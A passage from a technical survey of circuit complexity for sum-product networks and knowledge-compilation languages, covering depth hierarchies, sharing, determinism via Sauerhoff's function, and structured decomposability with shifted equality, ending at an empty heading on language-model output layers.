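In Delalleau and Bengio's second family of functions, the depth can grow while the number of inputs, n, stays fixed. Sum layers alternate with product layers, and each node takes as children all nodes but one from the layer below. With i product layers, the deep network has 2ni + 1 nodes above the leaves, while a three-layer network needs at least (n − 1)^i hidden nodes. For n = 10 and i = 5, this is 101 nodes against at least 59,049. Martens and Medabalimi describe the result as being about decomposable networks, but the deep networks that Delalleau and Bengio construct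 aren't decomposable. With three inputs, for example, one product multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ + x₃, which gives an x₁² term.

### Adding one more layer of products

None of this shows that a network with ten layers can do better than one with eight. Deeper networks are easier to compare by product-depth, which is the largest number of product nodes on any path from a circuit's root to a leaf. A flat mixture has product-depth 1, and the four-layer EQUAL network has product-depth 2.

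Martens and Medabalimi prove that every additional layer of products helps. For each d ≥ 1, there is a function that has a network of product-depth d + 1 and size O(n²), but for which every network of product-depth d has size at least

n^Ω((log n)^(1/2d)).

This bound, 2^Ω((log n)^(1 + 1/2d)), is super-polynomial but not exponential, since an exponential bound would have a power of n in the exponent. As a power of n, the bound has an exponent that grows very slowly. For d = 3 and a million variables, (log₂ n)^(1/6) is about 1.65. If we ignore the unknown constants, the lower bound for the shallower network is then only n^1.65 nodes, less than the n² allowed for the deeper one. For d = 1, EQUAL already gives an exponential gap.

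The theorem adapts a 2009 result by Raz and Yehudayoff about multilinear circuits, which are arithmetic circuits in which every node computes a polynomial with no variable raised to a power above 1. These circuits may subtract, but their leaves must be variables or constants, whereas a sum-product network can use any single-variable function as a leaf. For binary inputs, any leaf function g(x) equals g(0) + (g(1) − g(0))x, so replacing each leaf with this expression turns a decomposable network into a multilinear circuit with the same product-depth.

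The other obstacle is that Raz and Yehudayoff's lower bound applies to circuits that are correct for all real inputs, while a network for binary data only has to be correct on 0s and 1s. But two multilinear polynomials that agree on all binary inputs are identical, so the bound still holds. The small circuits in the upper bound must also avoid subtraction, and Raz confirmed to Martens and Medabalimi that they do.

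### An exponential gap at every fixed depth

Chillara, Engels and colleagues (2018) later proved a much larger gap in *A Near-Optimal Depth-Hierarchy Theorem for Small-Depth Multilinear Circuits*. They construct functions that have circuits of size O(n) at product-depth d + 1 but need size 2^(n^Ω(1/d)) at product-depth d. For any fixed d, this lower bound is exponential in a power of n.

They also explain why Raz and Yehudayoff's functions couldn't give such a gap. At product-depth d, these functions need about 2^(n^(1/d)) nodes, and about that many are enough, so the circuit is still very large after adding a layer. For a million variables, for example, going from product-depth 2 to 3 reduces the size from about 2^1000 to about 2^100. A larger gap requires a function that a small circuit can compute once it has the extra layer.

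Chillara and colleagues build one by repeating a simple pattern. They start with the eight-variable polynomial

P = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)(x₅x₆ + x₇x₈).

The first-level polynomial is a product of m sums, each of two copies of P, with all copies on separate variables. Each further level is built the same way from copies of the previous level's polynomial. At the first level, each of the m sums expands into eight products of four variables, so the polynomial has a circuit of product-depth 2 with 25m + 1 nodes. At product-depth 1, it needs 2^Ω(m) nodes.

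The theorem is about multilinear circuits, but the circuits that prove its upper bound are also monotone and decomposable, because all coefficients are 1, nothing is subtracted, and the factors of each product have no variables in common. They aren't smooth, since the two copies in each sum depend on different variables. But every child of a sum is a product, so we can make them smooth by adding constant factors of 1 to existing products, which leaves the product-depth unchanged. Replacing the leaves as before extends the lower bound to sum-product networks, which therefore also have an exponential depth hierarchy.

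The proof uses rank under a random partition of the variables. It randomly sets most variables to 0 or 1 and assigns each of the others to one of two parts, Y or Z. It coordinates these choices so that the hard polynomial always becomes a product of factors of the form y + z, with y in Y and z in Z. Such a product has the highest possible rank, with each pair doubling it.

In a circuit of product-depth 1, by contrast, each term is a product of weighted sums of variables. The value matrix of a weighted sum has rank at most 2, however many variables the sum contains. It has the highest rank possible for its remaining variables only if no variables remain, or if exactly one y and one z remain. Each sum falls short of that rank with at least some constant probability. The shortfalls multiply across the term, so the term's rank is usually far too low, and the circuit needs exponentially many terms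 to reach the required rank. Induction on d extends the argument to deeper circuits.

The bound is close to the best possible because, for fixed d, applying the distributive law carefully removes one layer of products from any circuit of size s and leaves a circuit of size about 2^(s^(1/d)).

### Why depth stops helping

The hierarchy covers depths d that are fixed or grow more slowly than log n / log log n. At around that depth, n^(1/d) falls to log n, so the bound 2^(n^(1/d)) is only polynomial. Somewhat beyond that depth, adding more layers can reduce the size by at most a polynomial factor. Martens and Medabalimi, adapting another theorem by Raz and Yehudayoff, show that any smooth and decomposable network of size s has an equivalent one of size O(s³) and depth O(log n · log s), which is O((log n)²) if s is polynomial in n.

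Even parity shows how this is possible. The circuit that reads one bit at a time has a path of length 2(n − 1), or 62 for n = 32. We can instead compute the parity of each half and combine them. For a block of bits with left half L and right half R,

E = ½ E(L)E(R) + ½ O(L)O(R) and O = ½ E(L)O(R) + ½ O(L)E(R),

where E is non-zero if the block has an even number of 1s, and O if it has an odd number. When n is a power of 2, the depth is 2 log₂ n, or 10 for n = 32. The number of nodes is 8n − 9, exactly as before, which is 247 for n = 32.

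The general construction also cuts the computation in the middle. Yin and Zhao, in *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), describe a version for networks whose nodes have at most two children. Any network can be converted to this form with a polynomial increase in size. Let F(v) be the function that node v computes. For a node t below v, let M(v, t) be the factor that multiplies F(t) inside F(v). This is the h in t · h + r from the proof of the decomposition theorem.

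Suppose that the scope of v has more than m variables but at most 2m. We call a product node a cut node if its scope has more than m variables but each of its children's scopes has at most m. Every monomial of F(v) comes from choosing one child at each sum. Within that choice, the path that always follows the child with the larger scope passes through exactly one cut node. There can't be another cut node elsewhere, because the two would need more than 2m variables between them. This gives

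F(v) = the sum of F(t) · M(v, t) over all cut nodes t.

F(t) is the product of its two children's functions, each on at most m variables, and M(v, t) depends on fewer than m variables. So we can build F(v), which depends on at most 2m variables, from functions on at most m. The multipliers M split in a similar way. Each round doubles the maximum number of variables, so we reach the root after about log₂ n rounds.

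A network of size s has at most s² multipliers, and each is a sum of at most s products, which accounts for the s³ in the bound. The log s factor in the depth comes from using two-child sums to add as many as s terms. Yin and Zhao allow sums to have many children, which reduces the depth to O(log n).

A cubic increase can still be large. For a deep network with 10,000 nodes, the bound allows a shallower equivalent to have about 10¹² nodes, so the deep network may be much more practical.

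### Copying what a circuit shares

A circuit is a tree, also called a formula, if every node has at most one parent. Any circuit becomes a tree if we give each parent its own copy of every shared child and everything below it.

The size of the tree depends on the depth of the original circuit. In the parity circuit that reads one bit at a time, each Eᵢ needs its own copies of Eᵢ₋₁ and Oᵢ₋₁, so the tree roughly doubles with every bit. For n = 32, the 247 nodes become about 12.9 billion. The circuit that works with halves also has 247 nodes at n = 32, but its tree has only 2n² − 1 = 2,047 nodes.

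Yin and Zhao apply this idea to networks in general. They first reduce the depth to O(log n) while keeping the size polynomial, and then copy the shared nodes. Each node needs at most one copy for each path from the root, and there are at most n^O(log n) such paths, because each has length O(log n) and at most polynomially many choices at each step. Every network of polynomial size therefore has an equivalent tree of size n^O(log n), which answers their question by showing that sharing can never save an exponential number of nodes.

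Sharing subcircuits can still reduce a network's size by a super-polynomial factor. Martens and Medabalimi adapt a theorem by Raz and Yehudayoff to give a function that has a shared network of size O(n^(4/3)), while every tree computing it has size n^Ω(log n). The original circuit has O(n) nodes with up to O(n^(1/3)) children each, and making it smooth can add one product per edge, which accounts for the exponent 4/3. Together, the two results settle how much forbidding sharing can increase size in the worst case, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For n = 100, if we ignore the constants, the shared network has about 464 nodes and the tree has about 19 trillion.

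Yin and Zhao also construct a function with a shared network of size O(n log n) and depth O(log n), and prove that any tree computing it has super-polynomial size if the tree's depth grows more slowly than log n. Martens and Medabalimi's hard function has a shared network of size O(n^(4/3)) by the theorem that Yin and Zhao cite, although Yin and Zhao call it unclear whether a small one exists. The earlier separation is therefore stronger in one respect, because it applies to trees of any depth. Yin and Zhao's bound leaves open whether a deeper tree for their own function could be small.

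### Algorithms that learn trees

The increase in size from forbidding sharing matters in practice because, according to Yin and Zhao, almost all algorithms that learn a probabilistic circuit's structure from data output a tree, or build a tree first and then merge parts of it. Martens and Medabalimi give the example of Gens and Domingos's 2013 algorithm, which always produces trees.

No such algorithm can output a polynomial-size circuit for Martens and Medabalimi's hard function, however much data it has. Merging duplicate parts afterwards can make the circuit small, but the algorithm still needs enough time and memory to build the large tree first. An algorithm could avoid this by sharing nodes while it builds the circuit. The hard function was constructed to make trees large, so it isn't evidence of how often sharing would help on real data.

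The n^O(log n) upper bound guarantees that a tree of that size exists, but not that a tree-learning algorithm will find it. A poor choice of how to split the variables can make the tree exponentially larger. For the parity of 32 bits, splitting off one bit at a time requires a tree with billions of nodes, while repeatedly dividing the bits into halves requires only 2,047.

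## The cost of determinism

Determinism can also make circuits exponentially larger. Unlike limits on depth or sharing, however, it also makes it easy to find the most probable state of a distribution and to count the states that satisfy a logical condition.

*On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (Choi and Darwiche, 2017) explains what determinism does by splitting a circuit into subcircuits. A subcircuit starts at the root and keeps one child of each sum and all children of each product. If the circuit is smooth and decomposable, the leaves of each subcircuit determine exactly one state, and the product of its weights is its coefficient. The circuit's value at a state is the sum of the coefficients of that state's subcircuits. For example, 2x + ¬x + 3x has three subcircuits, two of which belong to the state X = 1, where the value is 2 + 3 = 5.

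In a deterministic circuit, each state has at most one subcircuit with a non-zero coefficient. This is why the maximum and counting passes described earlier give correct answers.

Determinism rules out ordinary mixture models. Suppose every patient at a clinic has either flu or a cold, and the symptoms are independent given the illness. The distribution of symptoms is then a weighted sum of two products. If both illnesses can cause a fever with a cough, both children of the sum are non-zero for that state, so the circuit isn't deterministic. A deterministic circuit can represent the same distribution, for instance by branching on the symptoms one at a time, but it may need many more nodes.

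### Sauerhoff's function

The standard example of a function for which determinism is expensive comes from Sauerhoff's *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Combinatorial Rectangles* (2000). Its input is an n × n matrix X of bits. Let g be 1 if the sum of a list of bits is divisible by 3, and 0 otherwise. The function is

Rₙ(X) = g(row 1) + g(row 2) + … + g(row n) mod 2,

Cₙ(X) = the same sum over the columns, mod 2,

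Sₙ(X) = Rₙ(X) ∨ Cₙ(X).

A matrix passes the row test if an odd number of its rows have sums divisible by 3, and Sₙ is 1 if the matrix passes the row test, the column test or both. For example, the matrix with rows 111, 010 and 100 has row sums 3, 1 and 1, so it passes the row test. Its column sums are 2, 2 and 1, so it fails the column test, and S₃ is 1.

Each test has a small OBDD on its own. A program that reads the matrix row by row needs to store only the current row's sum modulo 3 and the parity of the number of divisible rows so far. That makes six possible states, so Rₙ has an OBDD with at most six decision nodes per bit. Reading the matrix column by column gives an equally small OBDD for Cₙ. As Bova and colleagues point out, joining the two with an OR gives a DNNF for Sₙ of size O(n²). For n = 20, with 400 variables, about 15,000 nodes are enough.

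Only the OR at the top of this circuit isn't deterministic. A matrix that passes both tests satisfies both children of this OR, and Sauerhoff shows that this happens for a quarter of all matrices, up to an exponentially small error. Removing this one overlap requires an exponentially larger circuit, because every d-DNNF for Sₙ has at least 2^Ω(n) nodes. With N = n² variables, this lower bound is 2^Ω(√N), compared with O(N) nodes for the DNNF.

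### Why disjoint rectangles don't work

A d-DNNF of size s that computes Sₙ gives a cover of Sₙ by at most s disjoint balanced rectangles, so every d-DNNF for Sₙ must be large if every such cover needs many rectangles.

Four rectangles are enough if they may overlap. Suppose the matrix is split into its top rows and its bottom rows. The matrix passes the row test if exactly one part has an odd number of divisible rows, which gives two rectangles, one for each part that could be the odd one. Splitting the matrix into left and right columns gives two more for the column test.

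The argument that disjoint rectangles can't do nearly as well uses partitions of the matrix entries into two equal parts. A row or column is mixed if each part contains at least two of its bits. Sauerhoff proves that for large n, every such partition has at least 0.7n mixed rows or at least 0.7n mixed columns.

Suppose m rows are mixed. Two bits can add 0, 1 or 2 to a row's sum, which covers every remainder modulo 3, so neither part determines whether a mixed row's sum is divisible by 3. Adding the results of many such rows modulo 2 removes almost all of the remaining bias. In every rectangle for this partition, the number of matrices that pass the row test therefore differs from the number that fail by at most a fraction 2^(−m) + 3^(−m) of all 2^(n²) matrices.

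The lower bound needs this balance to hold separately among the matrices that pass the column test and among those that fail it. Sauerhoff proves this by fixing most of the matrix and leaving four bits free, two from each part, in each of a chosen set of mixed rows. He chooses the rows so that all the free bits in any one column belong to the same part. The column test then splits into a contribution from each part, so fixing its result cuts a rectangle into only two smaller rectangles. He uses a random choice to show that he can keep at least one sixteenth of the mixed rows, and the difference remains exponentially small.

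A rectangle that contains only matrices with Sₙ = 1 has no matrix that fails both tests. If many rows are mixed, the balance among matrices that fail the column test implies that the rectangle also has almost none that pass only the row test. The balance among those that pass the column test implies that about as many pass both tests as pass only the column test. If many columns are mixed, the same holds with the tests exchanged. In either case, the number of matrices in the rectangle that pass both tests differs from the number that pass exactly one by at most an exponentially small fraction of all matrices.

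Half of all matrices pass exactly one test, and a quarter pass both. If the rectangles are disjoint, each matrix counts once, so the small differences between the two groups within each rectangle must add up to about a quarter of all matrices. This takes exponentially many rectangles. The small DNNF avoids this problem with an overlapping cover, which counts a matrix once for each test it passes.

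Bova and colleagues report that Sauerhoff's proof also works if the smaller part contains only a third of the variables, which is what the cover theorem requires. The bound is weak for matrices of moderate size. Keeping a sixteenth of 0.7n rows gives an exponent of only about n/23, so the bound is almost trivial for a 100 × 100 matrix.

### From a conditional to an unconditional separation

In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), Darwiche and Marquis had already shown that d-DNNFs can be much larger than equivalent DNNFs, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, each containing the one before. Most researchers believe it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

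The result that removes this assumption had appeared two years earlier in a different field. Sauerhoff had used his function to compare two kinds of nondeterministic read-once branching programs, which test each variable at most once on any path. The function has small programs if an input may have several accepting paths, but needs exponentially large ones if each input may have at most one. In 2016, Bova and colleagues showed that the rectangle bound behind this result also applies to d-DNNFs, which made the separation unconditional. They left open whether a short DNF, an OR of ANDs of literals, can also require an exponentially large d-DNNF.

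A year later, Choi and Darwiche extended the separation to probabilistic circuits. Relabelling the gates of the small DNNF as sums and products gives a circuit for Rₙ + Cₙ, the number of tests that a matrix passes. Normalising this function gives a distribution in which a matrix that passes both tests is twice as probable as one that passes exactly one. The circuit is smooth and decomposable and has O(n²) nodes. By the support map, every deterministic, decomposable and monotone circuit for this distribution has at least 2^Ω(n) nodes.

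Leland and Choi prove that the size gap between deterministic and nondeterministic circuits remains even when small errors are allowed. Allowing negative constants doesn't close the gap either, because de Colnet and Mengel show that subtraction doesn't make deterministic circuits smaller.

### The queries that become hard

Without determinism, even deciding whether some state has a value above a given threshold is NP-complete for smooth and decomposable circuits. Choi and Darwiche prove this using naive Bayes models, which have one class variable and several features that are independent given the class, like the illness and symptoms above.

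A naive Bayes model has a small deterministic circuit if the class is one of the circuit's variables, because each value of the class makes the terms for all other values zero. Setting the leaves of the class variable to 1 sums it out. The circuit stays small, smooth and decomposable, but it is no longer deterministic because its terms now overlap. Its most probable state is the combination of features with the highest probability summed over the classes. Deciding whether any combination exceeds a given probability is NP-complete, so finding the circuit's most probable state must be hard too.

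This argument also shows that determinism doesn't make it easy to maximise over some variables while summing over others. The circuit was deterministic before we summed out the class, yet finding the most probable features with the class summed out is the same hard problem. Determinism only makes it easy to find the most probable complete state, or the most probable completion of an observation.

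A circuit can make marginals easy to compute while leaving the most probable state hard to find, even though for graphical models in general, computing marginals is at least as hard as finding the most probable state. This is possible because the hard part of computing marginals is done when we build the circuit. An efficient compiler from graphical models to smooth and decomposable circuits would also let us find most probable states. For any threshold, we could write a formula that is true for exactly those states whose probability exceeds the threshold, compile it, and count its satisfying states. But this requires compiling a new circuit for each query instead of using the one we have.

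A circuit learned from data has no compiler of this kind. Choi and Darwiche conclude that learning a non-deterministic circuit should bring some other benefit to make up for the lost query. Possible benefits are a smaller circuit, a simpler learning algorithm or a better statistical fit.

### Finding the weights

*Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (2022) notes that determinism is useful in compilation even when the most probable state is not needed. A Bayesian network specifies a distribution with tables of conditional probabilities, and the probability of each state is a product of table entries. There is always a deterministic circuit that uses only these entries as weights, so the compiler only has to look for a small graph.

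Choi and Darwiche prove that this can fail without determinism. Suppose that a smooth and decomposable circuit computes a function whose values are all 0 or 1, and that its only constants are 0 and 1. Its value at a state is then the number of non-zero subcircuits for that state. Since this number is never more than 1, the circuit must be deterministic, apart from any parts that contribute nothing. A non-deterministic circuit for the same function needs other constants. For x₁ ∨ x₂, one such circuit is

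x₁(½x₂ + ¬x₂) + (½x₁ + ¬x₁)x₂,

where each term contributes ½ at the state (1,1).

When the only constants are 0 and 1, the sum Rₙ + Cₙ has a circuit of size O(n²), but every smooth and decomposable circuit that outputs exactly Sauerhoff's function Sₙ is exponentially large. A compiler may therefore have to search for weights as well as a graph to benefit from dropping determinism. All the compilation techniques that Choi and Darwiche knew of in 2017 took their weights directly from the model.

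### A map of eight classes

De Colnet and Mengel place these results in a larger comparison of eight classes of monotone circuits. The circuits in each class are either decomposable or weakly decomposable, and may also be smooth, deterministic or both. Weak decomposability, also called consistency, lets a variable recur under a product if it keeps the same sign.

| Group | Classes that are equally succinct | More succinct than | Incomparable with |
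|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weakly decomposable | 2, 3 and 4 | none |
| 2 | decomposable; smooth and decomposable; smooth and weakly decomposable | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | deterministic and weakly decomposable | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | deterministic and decomposable; the same with smoothness; smooth, deterministic and weakly decomposable | none | none |

Where the table lists one class as more succinct than another, the gap in circuit size is exponential for some functions. Two classes are incomparable if each has much smaller circuits than the other for some functions. None of these results depends on an unproved assumption.

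Under weak decomposability, any AND of negation-free clauses, such as (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), is already a valid circuit. Some short formulas of this kind, with two variables per clause, need exponentially large DNNFs, so weak decomposability can save an exponential number of nodes.

The saving disappears if the circuit must also be smooth. Making x₁ ∨ x₂ smooth in the usual way introduces ¬x₂ into the first clause, while the second clause still contains x₂, so the AND is no longer weakly decomposable. If a weakly decomposable circuit is smooth, any variable that occurs in both children of a product is redundant in one of them. Suppose x occurs unnegated in both children. By smoothness, every subcircuit of each child contains x, so both children are zero unless x = 1. We can therefore replace x with 1 in a copy of one child without changing the product. Peharz and colleagues' conversion, described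 earlier, removes all such repetitions with only a polynomial increase in size.

Therefore, only circuits that lack smoothness can achieve the exponential reduction in size, and these circuits don't support computing marginals in one pass. Making such a circuit smooth while keeping it weakly decomposable can require an exponential increase in size.

Dropping determinism and weakening decomposability help with different functions, which is why groups 2 and 3 are incomparable. To find a function that weakening decomposability helps with, de Colnet and Mengel start with one of the hard formulas without negations. They replace each clause x ∨ y with (¬z ∧ x) ∨ (z ∧ y), with a new variable z for each clause. The value of z determines which side can be true, so the circuit is deterministic, and it is still weakly decomposable. But the new function has no small DNNF. Variables such as z can be removed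 efficiently from a DNNF, leaving a circuit that is true whenever some value of z would make the original true, so a small DNNF for the new function would give a small one for the hard formula.

The other direction uses Sauerhoff's function Sₙ restricted to matrices with exactly k ones. This restricted function still has a small DNNF for every k, because a circuit can count the ones with only a polynomial increase in size. If it also had a small d-DNNF for every k, joining these circuits with ORs would give a small d-DNNF for Sₙ, since no matrix satisfies two of them. But every d-DNNF for Sₙ is exponentially large, so the same must be true of the restricted function for some k.

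Weak decomposability doesn't help for this k. If a certificate left out some variable, we could flip that variable and still satisfy the circuit, but the number of ones would change. Every certificate must therefore contain every variable. De Colnet and Mengel show that a weakly decomposable circuit with this property can be made smooth without making it much larger or losing determinism. Converting the result to a decomposable circuit would give a small d-DNNF, which doesn't exist.

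## The cost of one fixed way of splitting the variables

In a structured circuit, every product must split its variables along the same vtree. Computing marginals doesn't require this restriction. Its main benefit is that a program can multiply two circuits efficiently if they share a vtree. *New Compilation Languages Based on Structured Decomposability* (Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche, 2008) introduced the restriction for logical circuits, where multiplication corresponds to taking the AND of two circuits.

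### What a shared vtree makes possible

To multiply two circuits with the same vtree, we create a node uv for every pair of nodes u and v, one from each circuit, that have the same scope. If both are sums, uv is the sum of all products of a child of u with a child of v, and the weights multiply too. If both are products, uv pairs up the factors that have the same scope, as described earlier. At the leaves, two functions of the same variable multiply to give another function of that variable. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) gives a bound for structured d-DNNFs that is proportional to the product of the two sizes. Two circuits of 1,000 nodes thus give one of about a million nodes at most, and multiplying ten such circuits could give one of 10³⁰ nodes.

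Suppose one circuit represents the joint distribution of component failures in a machine, and another outputs 1 if at least three components have failed and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two circuits and summing the result over all states gives the probability of at least three failures. *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (2019) lists two other uses: computing the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and compiling a long formula by combining circuits for its parts.

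Without a shared vtree, multiplication can be intractable. Let A be 1 if every row of an m × m grid of bits contains exactly one 1, and let B be the same for columns. Each has a structured circuit of size O(m²), but A's circuit groups the bits by row and B's groups them by column. The product AB is 1 only for grids with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Given a smooth and decomposable circuit for AB, we could compute the permanent of any m × m matrix (aᵢⱼ) in one pass by replacing each leaf xᵢⱼ with aᵢⱼ and each negated leaf with 1. Computing permanents is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. An efficient way to multiply any two decomposable circuits would therefore let us solve all these counting problems efficiently.

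The shared vtree also limits what a small circuit can compute. De Colnet and Mengel point out that it forces every term in the decomposition theorem to use the same balanced partition. The rank bound therefore applies, so a function with high rank under every balanced partition has no small structured circuit.

### Shifted equality

The function EQUAL has a small structured circuit because a vtree can put each bit next to the bit it must match. In shifted equality, the matching pairs depend on a shift given in the input, so no single vtree can do this for every shift. The input is two n-bit strings x and y and a shift s from 0 to n − 1, written in binary. The output is 1 if xᵢ = yᵢ₊ₛ for every i, where positions past n wrap around to the start, and 0 otherwise. For example, x = 1000 matches y = 0100 with a shift of 1. *Exponential Separation between Quantum and Classical Ordered Binary Decision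 Diagrams* (2022) attributes the function to JaJa, Prasanna and Simon.

A decomposable circuit can branch on the shift. Its root is a sum with one child per shift, and each child is a product of the literals that specify s and the n factors

xᵢyᵢ₊ₛ + ¬xᵢ¬yᵢ₊ₛ.

Across all shifts there are n² different factors of this kind, each with one sum and two products. These nodes, the leaves, the shift products and the root add up to 3n² + 5n + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 nodes. The circuit is smooth, decomposable, deterministic and monotone. For n = 90, it has 24,765 nodes and 187 variables.

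This circuit isn't structured, because different shifts pair the bits differently. To see that no structured circuit can be small, take any vtree and ignore the shift bits. Some node of the vtree has between one third and two thirds of the 2n remaining variables below it. Suppose that a of these are bits of x and b are bits of y, and let t = a + b. The number of pairs (xᵢ, yⱼ) that this partition separates is

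a(n − b) + b(n − a) = nt − 2ab.

Every pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) has to match under exactly one of the n shifts, so the average number of separated pairs per shift is t − 2ab/n. Because ab is at most t²/4, this average is at least t − t²/(2n). For t between 2n/3 and 4n/3, this bound is smallest at the two endpoints, where it equals 4n/9. So at least one shift separates 4n/9 or more of the pairs that must match.

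We now fix the shift bits to that value, which doesn't make the circuit larger. Each separated pair doubles the rank of the value matrix, just as in EQUAL, so the circuit has at least 2^(4n/9) nodes. For n = 90, this is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion nodes, compared with 24,765 without the vtree.

For example, let n = 4 and suppose the vtree separates {x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂} from the other four bits. It then separates no matching pairs under a shift of 0, two under a shift of 1 or 3, and all four under a shift of 2. A different vtree could separate few pairs under a shift of 2, but it would separate many under some other shift.

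The bound holds for structured circuits that subtract, because the rank argument doesn't depend on signs. It also holds for structured DNNFs, by the fooling-set argument for EQUAL. In *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (2015), Beame and Liew had already derived a weaker bound of 2^Ω(√n) for SDDs from the communication complexity of shifted equality.

Shifted equality is an artificial function, but Beame and Liew also found hard functions that come from database queries. In a probabilistic database, each row is present with some probability, and the lineage of a query is the Boolean function that is true for exactly the sets of rows that make the query true. Beame and Liew prove that for a natural class of queries, the lineage either has a linear-size OBDD or needs an exponentially large SDD. *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation*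 extends the lower bound to structured d-DNNFs. One of the queries with large SDDs has polynomial-size decision diagrams that test the variables in different orders on different paths. Dropping the fixed vtree can therefore make a circuit exponentially smaller on a realistic task too.

### A function that is never zero

De Colnet and Mengel prove another exponential lower bound for structured circuits, using a function based on a graph. Each vertex i of the graph has a variable xᵢ, and the function is the product over all edges (i, j) of

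1 + max(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each edge contributes a factor of 2 if at least one of its ends is 1, and a factor of 1 otherwise. The function is positive everywhere, so covering its support gives no useful bound, but the rank of its value matrix does. If a partition separates the two ends of an edge, the value matrix of that edge's factor has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2), so its rank is 2. If a partition separates the ends of m edges that share no vertices, and no other edges join these vertices, then setting all other variables to 0 gives a matrix of rank 2ᵐ, the product of the m ranks. Edges to the remaining vertices only multiply whole rows and columns by positive numbers, which leaves the rank unchanged.

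De Colnet and Mengel use expander graphs with n vertices, each of which has three neighbours. For some constant c > 0, every set of at most half the vertices has at least c times as many neighbours outside it as it has members. Every balanced partition then separates the ends of at least cn/81 suitable edges, so a structured circuit needs at least 2^(cn/81) nodes, even if it can subtract. The factor c/81 makes the bound weak for moderate n. Since c can't exceed 1, the bound is at most about 5,200 nodes when n = 1,000.

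The function has a circuit of size O(n), because max(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ + xⱼ − xᵢxⱼ. But this circuit isn't decomposable, since each variable occurs in three factors, so the result doesn't separate structured circuits from decomposable ones. Shifted equality does separate them. Adding a small constant makes it positive everywhere as well and changes the rank by at most 1, so the gap remains exponential.

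### OBDDs, SDDs and structured d-DNNFs

OBDDs, SDDs and structured d-DNNFs all follow a vtree, but OBDDs are the most restrictive, followed by SDDs. Structured d-DNNFs are more general than SDDs because the conditions at a branch don't have to cover every case.

| Class | AND | OR and negation | Savings over the class in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBDD | polynomial | polynomial | – |
| SDD | polynomial | polynomial | exponential for some functions |
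| Structured d-DNNF | polynomial | can cause super-polynomial growth | super-polynomial for some functions |
| d-DNNF | intractable unless P = NP | OR can cause exponential growth; negation open in 2024 | exponential for some functions |

The table's entries for the first three classes are for combining circuits that share an order or a vtree. The last row follows from shifted equality, whose small circuit is deterministic, and from Sauerhoff's function, which is the OR of two functions with small OBDDs.

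Bova proved in 2016 that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs. According to *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation*, researchers had until then conjectured that the gap was only quasi-polynomial, meaning that every SDD of size s would have an equivalent OBDD of size about s^((log s)^c), for some constant c.

It took until 2024 to find out whether structured d-DNNFs are more succinct than SDDs. Vinall-Smeeth proved that they are in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*. The proof relies on the fact that negating an SDD is easy. An SDD has the form

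(P₁ ∧ S₁) ∨ (P₂ ∧ S₂) ∨ … ∨ (Pₖ ∧ Sₖ),

where exactly one of the conditions Pᵢ is true for any input. We can therefore negate the whole expression by negating each Sᵢ and leaving the conditions alone. In a structured d-DNNF, by contrast, all the conditions may be false, and negating the Sᵢ would incorrectly leave the result false in that case.

Vinall-Smeeth constructs functions f that have a structured d-DNNF of size s but whose negations require structured DNNFs of size s^Ω̃(log s), where the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors. Any SDD for f must be about that large too, because a small SDD for f would give a small SDD for its negation.

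The construction starts from a known function that is an OR of 2^Õ(k) mutually exclusive terms, each with at most k literals. Under one particular partition, covering the inputs where this function is 0 takes 2^Ω̃(k²) rectangles. To make the function hard under every balanced partition, Vinall-Smeeth replaces each variable with an OR of many copies and adds input bits that select a permutation of the copies. For any balanced partition, some permutation places copies of every original variable in both parts. Setting the unwanted copies to 0 then recovers the original function under the hard partition. The permutation bits play the same role as the shift in shifted equality.

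Similar arguments show that taking the OR of two structured d-DNNFs can cause the same growth in size, even if they share a vtree. They also show that the separation holds for probabilistic versions of these classes. Vinall-Smeeth leaves open whether the gap between structured d-DNNFs and SDDs can be exponential.

Choi, Mengel and colleagues (2026) have since proposed tree decision diagrams, a class of structured d-DNNFs that keeps the efficient operations of OBDDs but is more succinct. Changing the vtree partway through a computation can also reduce the increase in size that a fixed vtree causes. Berkholz and Micun study proofs in which each line is a circuit, and show that proofs with a single vtree can be exponentially longer than OBDD proofs that may change the variable order.

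### Models that read the variables in a fixed order

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence one variable at a time. At each step it is in one of k hidden states, and that state determines the distributions of the current variable and the next state. Like the fixed-order machines of Martens and Medabalimi, the model corresponds to a structured circuit of size on the order of nk² for n variables. The circuit's vtree splits off one variable at a time.

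Given the hidden state at some point in the sequence, the variables before that point are independent of those after it. The distribution is therefore a sum of k terms, one for each value of the hidden state, and each term is a function of the earlier variables times a function of the later ones. So k must be at least the rank of the value matrix for every cut in the sequence.

To represent the uniform distribution over the inputs that satisfy shifted equality, the model needs at least 2^(n/2) hidden states, or about 35 trillion for n = 90. A general decomposable circuit needs only 24,765 nodes for the same n. Whatever order the model reads the variables in, we can cut the sequence where it has read exactly n of the 2n bits of x and y. By the earlier calculation with t = n, some shift separates at least n/2 of the pairs that must match, which gives the lower bound on hidden states. This bound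 holds even if the model has different transition probabilities at every step.

Most of this gap comes from fixing how the variables split, not from arranging them in a line instead of a tree. *On Limitations of Structured (Deterministic) DNNFs* proves that every structured DNNF has an equivalent nondeterministic OBDD of at most quasi-polynomial size, and that a polynomial bound is impossible. A nondeterministic OBDD reads the variables in a fixed order but can have several possible transitions at each step, much like a hidden Markov model moving between hidden states. The support map therefore implies that some distributions with small structured circuits need super-polynomially many hidden states when represented as hidden Markov models.

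### The output layer in language modelling

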